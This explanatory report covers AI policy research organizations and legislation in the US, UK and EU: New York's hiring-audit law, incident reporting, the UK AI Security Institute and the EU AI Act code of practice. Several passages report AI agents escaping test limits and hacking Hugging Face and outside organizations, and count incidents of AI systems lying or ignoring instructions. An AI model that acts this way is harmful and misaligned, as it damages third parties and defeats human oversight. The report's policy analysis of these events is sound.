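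The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR studies who does the hidden work behind AI and who is harmed by it, and it tries to involve those people as researchers. In its Data Workers' Inquiry, people who label data and moderate content investigated their own workplaces.

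The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are older Washington organizations that rely more on law. CDT asks what rules schools, employers and agencies should follow. It analyzes bills and also surveys teachers and students. EPIC looks for violations of privacy and consumer law, using public-records requests, lawsuits and complaints to regulators. In 2019 it complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, whose software analyzed job applicants' faces in video interviews. HireVue later dropped the facial analysis but said it did so because the feature added little to its predictions, so it is hard to know how much the complaint mattered.

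AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions in Europe and often asks the public for data that companies will not release. It once helped collect credit reports from volunteers so that journalists could examine the scores issued by Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau. Volunteers are rarely typical of the population, but outsiders would have had almost no data without them.

### What New York's hiring audits revealed

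New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, put one of these groups' favorite remedies into practice. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check them every year for differences by race and sex. It must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit's main figure is

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

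If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues from Cornell University, Data & Society and elsewhere. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies could use identical software and only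 one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have good reason not to publish them, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more.

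The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and university researchers then collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that six people spent hundreds of hours on the search. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The team archived the documents, copied their results into a common format and compared them. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

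The most serious flaw was missing data, since many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true rate for women is 42 of 120, or 35 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 after allowing for such possibilities. The audits therefore cannot rule out discrimination, though this finding does not show that the tools discriminate.

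Under the law, audits of tools that score applicants compare how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top few could pass this test and still reject nearly everyone from one group. Gerchick and colleagues' findings support a permanent public collection of audits in a standard format. In separate interviews, auditors told researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Data & Society that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

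In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reached a similar conclusion about how the city enforced the law. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. His findings closely match those of both studies, but his staff may not have used either study.

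The New York City Council has since ordered research into how automated tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). Illinois went further. Since January 1, 2026, its civil rights law has required notice and prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there is responsible for the tool's effects and cannot comply just by publishing them.

### Do warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms?

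Many people who study these harms think that organizations such as GovAI draw attention away from them. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Alex Hanna, then DAIR's research director, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. The argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so people who suffer discrimination now may have to wait while researchers work on disasters that might never happen. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "Distraction Argument". They also report a complaint from the other side, that calls for justice and inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

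Some also argue that talk of catastrophe helps large companies. AI Now says that predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most mental work, make the companies' preferred future look inevitable. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed a plan to regulate the industry. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public.

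In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. However, sincere warnings can still lead to rules that suit the largest companies, and Karpf's objection to self-regulation does not depend on anyone lying.

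*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on distraction. It reports three survey experiments from 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either AI destroying humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment.

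People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Another test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize its 1,063 respondents, and messages about human extinction had the least. An organization that fears extinction may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

The experiments tested only what people thought after reading a few headlines. The distraction argument is more plausible for staff time and grant money than for public opinion, because both are limited. A senator's staff can work on only so many bills in a year, and a foundation that pays for a study of bioterrorism cannot spend the same money on a study of welfare software. Testing the argument there would require tracking grants and staff time over several years.

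### Could the two sides share remedies?

Academic research on AI ethics and AI safety is mostly separate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, split about evenly between the two fields, and used a language model to score how seriously each paper dealt with the other field. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged and found only 59 papers that made a real attempt to connect the two. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, though fewer than 2 percent did so. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores and changed some of their own after reading its explanations, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

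Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations on papers stayed within one group. But they sorted authors by keywords, and by that method half of those with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. The division between people may therefore be less sharp than the 83 percent figure suggests.

The two fields do separate research, but their policies can be compatible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study audits, transparency and weak governance. New York's experience is useful to anyone designing audits of frontier models. For instance, a regulator can check whether a company meets the revenue and spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act far more easily than it can check how much weight an employer gives to a score.

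Incident reporting could also serve both sides, but only if the law defines an incident broadly. A law that required reports of critical safety incidents at frontier developers would probably not cover a much simpler program that caused thousands of people to lose benefits. The two sides could support the same kind of law and still disagree about most of what it should cover.

AI Now does not reject safety work itself. According to the institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November 2026 and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Those methods have long been used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but they are harder to apply to a system whose abilities change with every new version, which is much of what worries GovAI and RAND.

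### State laws, data centers and government AI

Both sides have objected to federal bills that would override state laws, though for different reasons. Charlie Bullock and ARI criticized preemption while debating how to regulate frontier models. The AI Now Institute opposes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act because it would take away some of the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that would speed up data center construction in return for token protections for electricity customers.

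A compromise could easily split this opposition. Adam Thierer's plan for R Street would strengthen federal oversight of frontier models while stopping states from requiring bias audits. People who care only about catastrophic risk might accept that trade if the federal rules were good enough, but those who work on hiring discrimination would lose a great deal. If Congress passed such a law, attention to catastrophic risk would have displaced protection against discrimination.

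The two sides disagree more clearly about data centers. In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, a guide for communities that want to stop, slow or restrict them. It argues that very large data centers use up scarce resources, cause pollution, raise household energy bills and seldom deliver the economic benefits that companies promise. It also suggests weaker protections where a ban is not feasible. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, wants faster permits for data centers with strong security. If a town refuses a data center and the developer builds it somewhere else, the refusal does not make a frontier model safer.

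AI Now says that voters rejected the AI buildout in the November midterms. This claim is too strong, since people vote for candidates for many reasons. The legal scholar Aziz Huq also sees public anger in the results, but thinks the response has to extend beyond individual towns. In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), he argues that although federal action is blocked for now, states and localities can take steps that lead toward national regulation.

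Rights groups want government agencies to put safeguards in place before they adopt an AI system. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong protections for constitutional rights. Getting agencies to follow rules is often harder than writing them. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (City & State New York, 2026) reports that the New York comptroller criticized the city's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to its own AI in 2023, and that three years later the city had only partly carried out his recommendations.

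## Which organizations shape AI policy in the United Kingdom?

In Britain, government departments write most of the bills that become law, and a government with a majority in the House of Commons usually gets them passed. Select committees question ministers and publish reports, but do not write bills. In the United States, by contrast, a think tank that cannot persuade one congressional committee can try another, or take its proposal to a state legislature.

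An outside researcher therefore needs the attention of a few ministers, their advisers and the officials in charge of the subject. Bypassing them seldom works. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support. According to UnHerd (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced such a bill in September 2026, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

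People move easily between government, research and industry. Henry de Zoete, who advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, now runs the government's AI Security Institute with Nate Burnikell. GovAI lends researchers to government departments. Matt Clifford organized Sunak's AI summit in 2023, wrote an AI plan for the Labour government that followed, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In September 2026 he took a senior job at Anthropic and at first planned to keep his ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). According to *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026), Clifford then agreed to step down but to stay for six months as interim chair.

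### A national system for reporting AI failures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, studies extreme risks, which could damage a whole society. For AI, these include biological weapons, the concentration of power, and reliance on untrustworthy systems, according to a copy of its AI page on Longterm Wiki. Much of its work concerns how the government would find out about a disaster and who would act.

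Tommy Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, which CLTR published in 2024, took aviation and medicine as its models. After a serious air accident in Britain, a specialist branch of government looks for the cause in order to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Airlines and pilots also report near misses, so investigators can learn from failures that hurt nobody. Shaffer Shane wanted the government to build something similar for AI:

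1. Public bodies would report failures in their own AI systems, such as one that wrongly stopped somebody's benefits. They could do this by expanding an existing standard for disclosing the algorithms they use.
2. The government would ask regulators and outside experts which serious incidents nobody was collecting.
3. The technology department would build a team to investigate incidents, and perhaps a trial database. It would start with the most urgent gap and might eventually collect reports from every regulator.

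The team would coordinate the response to a major incident and then look for its root causes, so that, for example, a hospital could learn from a failure at a bank. It would also pass early signs of larger dangers to the government's AI testers. Shaffer Shane said the lack of such reports was "leaving the UK government blind", according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*.

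His paper cites more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. The figure suggests that failures are common, but it depends on what journalists notice. The comparison with aviation also has limits, because an AI failure may go unnoticed in a way that a plane crash rarely does. Crash investigators can usually recover the flight recorder, but the company that built an AI system may hold the records that would explain its failure. An incident reporting system for AI would therefore probably need a legal duty to report and a right to see company records.

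Two years later, Britain still had no such system. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah wrote to the minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, how organizations could identify and report near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The bill was already in the House of Lords. A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI but left the details to later rules and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

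This is much closer to what CLTR wanted, though narrower. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. CLTR's list also included unfair benefits decisions and chatbots that give dangerous advice, which a cybersecurity law would probably miss.

CLTR deserves some credit for having a workable proposal ready, but the timing suggests that the summer's incidents influenced ministers more. CLTR was also not alone in backing the idea, and Shaffer Shane himself pointed out that the EU and the American and Chinese governments already supported incident reporting.

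CLTR has begun recording incidents itself. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which the AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or otherwise escaping their users' control. That was nearly double June's figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of the increase may come from more people using AI agents or looking for misbehavior. Because the AI Security Institute is a government body, CLTR now takes government money while pressing the government to change its policy.

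### Who could switch off a dangerous model?

In September 2025, CLTR published a report on emergency powers. It argued that the government could not intervene properly in an AI crisis and relied on "imperfect and fragile" voluntary promises from companies, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. TIME reported that the emergencies included terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. CLTR wanted a law that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents and would join the government in practicing its response. CLTR also asked for a national AI security strategy like Britain's for biological threats.

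Ministers can already make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they did not use that power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A law written for AI would be easier to use quickly. Its main weakness is that the most capable models run on servers abroad. Britain could block a service for British users, though this would cause some disruption at any hospital that depended on it, but it could not shut down a data center in Virginia or recall a model that people had already downloaded.

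The idea gained support a year later. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports that peers called for an "AI kill switch" and argues for less reliance on foreign technology. Howse (2026) writes in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October, Narayan added that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

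The government's amendment may go further than those statements suggest. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. A developer could fall under the rules because a British energy company used its model. Smith objects, with good reason given how broad the powers are, that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

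Smith also worries that companies will keep their best models out of Britain. She cites a GovAI finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so the British delays presumably had other causes, such as data protection rules. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

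### The Tony Blair Institute and the case for speed

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's organization, worries more that Britain will adopt AI too slowly. It is part think tank and part consultancy. Its hundreds of staff advise governments in dozens of countries, often by working in or near a leader's office. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle.

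The Tony Blair Institute wants ministers to use AI throughout public services, for instance to handle routine paperwork and help doctors decide which patients to see first. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says existing regulators need far more money, expertise and authority. If the government begins with a narrow bill on frontier AI, the institute wants it to improve regulators' abilities and the science of testing models.

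The evidence for its estimates of savings from AI is weaker. In 2024 the institute estimated that AI could save Britain's public-sector workers about a fifth of their time. Its researchers had asked GPT-4 which of nearly 20,000 work tasks from an American government database AI could help with. Critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, objected that a language model's answers are not evidence about real workplaces. The institute replied that experts could not practically assess so many tasks and that earlier academic work had used a similar method.

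The institute could have tried the tools in a few hospitals and benefits offices and compared the results with GPT-4's estimates, even though no panel of experts could easily rate 20,000 tasks. A tool that drafts a letter in seconds saves little time if a nurse must check every line or the hospital's computers cannot run it.

### Research on the public, and on security

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, studies how AI affects people and what they think of it. In late 2024, it worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to survey about 3,500 people. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. Eighty-eight percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that risked serious harm.

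These results suggest that regulation might help the Blair institute's cause, since people may be more willing to accept AI in public services if someone can stop a bad system. However, the survey did not include a question about how long people would wait for a better health service in return for stricter rules.

Ada has also tested whether existing law is enough. For a 2023 report, it asked lawyers what would happen to people harmed by AI in situations such as applying for a job or claiming benefits. The lawyers found that many would struggle to get redress, which makes Thierer's argument that old laws already cover AI look weaker in Britain.

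The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) writes mainly for national security officials. Its work can help calm fears as well as raise them. For example, it found only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 general election, and no clear evidence that they affected the result.

The Turing Institute depends heavily on public money. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defense and security and suggested that its future funding might depend on doing so. Its chief executive resigned that September. CETaS was well placed for the change, but researchers elsewhere in the institute had reason to wonder whether the government was choosing their research topics.

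### Did outside researchers create the AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before their release. Outside researchers have a stronger claim to credit for the institute than for any other British AI policy, and the order of events in 2023 gives some idea of how much they deserve.

In March 2023 the government published a plan for AI regulation that relied on existing regulators and included no testing institute. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, partly to build up Britain's own AI industry. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss AI's risks, including human extinction. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce.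 It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at Sunak's AI safety summit.

Some of the best-known proposals came too late to have prompted the taskforce's creation, though they could have influenced what it became. In June, the Blair institute called for a national laboratory to test AI, but the government had already funded the taskforce. In August, CLTR and CETaS published a framework by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) to inform the government's approach.

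Researchers had more influence on the institute's work. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it, and the taskforce made METR one of its first partners. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, whose nonprofit then included ARC Evals. Without such people, the government could still have started an institute but would probably have taken much longer to learn how to test a frontier model. Sunak decided to fund it, and warnings from company leaders may have influenced him as much as anything a think tank wrote.

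### Why has the frontier AI bill not arrived?

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill devoted to these rules. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers then considered a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, over which musicians and AI companies strongly disagreed.

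The AI Security Institute may have made it easier for the government to delay legislation, because companies have let it test their models without a law, though they can withdraw that permission. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had been working with the companies and Washington to "retain access" to models before their release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A law could guarantee access, or it could damage relations with the American companies whose cooperation the testers need.

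Uncertainty about the danger gives ministers another reason to wait. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, losing control of AI will become a significant risk. The AI Security Institute had already reported in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

Narayan's language has become firmer. He told Reuters the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to Walker Morris. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The amendment to the cyber bill suggests he may get some of the powers without a separate AI bill.

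On November 29 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The letter alarmed him, according to *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026). The next day he told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). CLTR had been making proposals about such risks for years, but the directors had tested the models themselves and could write to him as his own officials.

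## What part did research organizations play in the EU AI Act and its code of practice?

An EU law passes through several institutions, so researchers who fail to persuade one can try the next, whereas in Britain they mostly have to persuade the government. The European Commission writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each decide what they want to change. Negotiators from all three then agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

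The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing. It also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones that power ChatGPT. The Commission's first draft didn't include these duties, so they are a good test of what outsiders contributed.

### How did general-purpose models get into the Act?

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. It based a company's duties on its system's purpose, but a model that can draft contracts and write software has no single purpose. The proposal effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare adding these models later to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

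The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, helped the Commission estimate what its rules would cost businesses. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used those estimates to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the Center for Data Innovation had misused their figures, which applied only to high-risk systems.

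The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three, according to NEWS.am. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency late that year, drafted an article that left most general-purpose systems outside the rules. In Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Brussels team offered replacement articles that legislators could copy into the bill. A developer would have to:

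- make its system accurate, robust and secure, and meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks;
- give users safety information and register the system in an EU database; and
- let an outside body assess the system before it went on sale.

The institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose model could spread to hundreds of products, and that a small European firm building on an American model could not find or fix such a flaw. The institute acknowledged that ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI, had already made the point about small firms. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, proposed a definition of these systems similar to the institute's, but the similarity does not show whether one influenced the other.

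OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A week later the Council adopted a position that covered general-purpose systems but left the details to a later Commission decision. The position also exempted developers who forbade high-risk uses. The following spring, researchers from AI Now, DAIR and the Mozilla Foundation argued in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* that these models carry serious risks of their own. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models". ChatGPT probably did more than any paper to change legislators' minds, but groups that had worked on the problem since 2021 had wording ready when legislators wanted it.

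Companies generally wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for something risky. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents TIME obtained. Technology companies also lobbied to assess their own high-risk systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023).

Some of the opposition was European. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI, and President Macron, who openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. This weakened the Future of Life Institute's best political argument, that the burden would fall almost entirely on large American and Chinese companies. The institute could say this in 2022, but by late 2023 France and Germany had promising developers of their own. Together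 with Italy, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

### What did the final Act keep?

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission can change without a new law.

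The Future Society, a nonprofit active in Brussels, had proposed heavier duties for the most capable models that September. Others were also discussing tiered rules by then, so negotiators may have gotten the idea elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's influence is easier to judge because it published a list of requests during the trilogues. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wanted five main things:

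| Request in July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Basic duties for all models, heavier ones for those with systemic risk |
| Developers check who their customers are and how they use the system | No such duty |
| An outside body assesses each system | Developers carry out their own assessments |
| Developers cannot escape by forbidding high-risk uses | Developers of general-purpose models have duties whatever uses they forbid |
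| A new EU agency, the AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission |

The law covers general-purpose models, as the institute wanted, but includes neither of the checks it wanted on how customers and developers behave. The coverage had many possible causes, since Parliament and the AI Now group wanted it too.

Rights groups, including AlgorithmWatch, campaigned to make organizations assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The final Act requires this of public bodies and some companies.

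### Who wrote the code of practice?

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough. It leaves such details to a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply, but those that refuse must show compliance some other way.

In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, with attention to geography and gender, according to Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory. One group handled transparency and copyright. The others worked on systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. The drafting went as follows:

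1. Companies, academics, campaigners and national officials joined the process. There were about 1,000 participants for most of it and more than 1,400 by the end.
2. The experts published a first draft on November 14, 2024. They received 354 written comments, according to European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
3. They published a second draft on December 19 and asked for comments by January 15.
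4. They published a third in March 2025 and took comments until March 30.
5. The Commission published the final version on July 10, about two months late.

Participants therefore had less than four weeks, over Christmas, to respond to the second draft. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required hard to manage. A company with a policy department could keep up much more easily than a charity with one person working on AI.

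Researchers had more direct influence on the code of practice than on the Act, because some of them were writing the code. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally. Other GovAI staff advised on the scope of the Act through the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, advised the AI Office on the law behind the code's safety and security chapter. His institute is now writing a legal commentary on the same part of the Act with the University of Cambridge, which may also influence how lawyers interpret the rules.

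That chapter requires signatories to write and follow a safety framework. GovAI has studied such frameworks for years, which is a good reason to include Anderljung in the group. But GovAI spent 2025 advising AI companies on their frameworks, so it had working relationships with companies that Anderljung was helping to regulate. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025, four months after the code came out. Neither fact shows that anyone weakened the code. Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, and AI companies want to hire or consult most of them.

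### How discrimination dropped off the compulsory list

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess certain risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, included large-scale illegal discrimination among these risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies only had to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code kept the shorter compulsory list, but under it companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for other systemic risks.

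The drafters had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler programs can also discriminate. Still, the change made discrimination, the risk that rights groups had the most evidence about, the easiest for a company to set aside. Company lobbying may have contributed, and so may the drafters' own expertise, since several of them specialized in the risks that stayed compulsory.

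### Did companies have too much access?

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to object to the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper.

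Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission said it would share the minutes with all participants, and the chairs also planned to invite civil society organizations to further discussions. Separate meetings are defensible because the drafters needed to know whether companies could do what the code required. The timing of later contacts is harder to defend. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process, when other participants had little chance left to respond.

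Industry made the opposite complaint. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that civil society members led the working groups and that the rules were too prescriptive. Both complaints have some basis, because independent experts wrote the drafts while companies had extra opportunities to change them.

The AI Office had hired CEPS and two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, to support the drafting. The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews (2025). Contractors who organize a consultation have less power than those who write the text, but if they summarize hundreds of comments, they can still affect which ones the drafters notice.

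### Who signed, and who enforces it?

A day after the code was published, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI then signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

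The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

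That summer's incidents have already tested the law. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers say it doesn't cover the incidents. The EU maintains that its existing rules are enough (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In November the Commission was still asking both companies for details.

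The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, who wanted general-purpose systems in the Act in 2022, now says enforcement is not at the level he would like. The Future Society and two other groups asked EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of penalties. They also want officials to be able to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their proposal revives part of the outside assessment that the Future of Life Institute failed to get in 2023.

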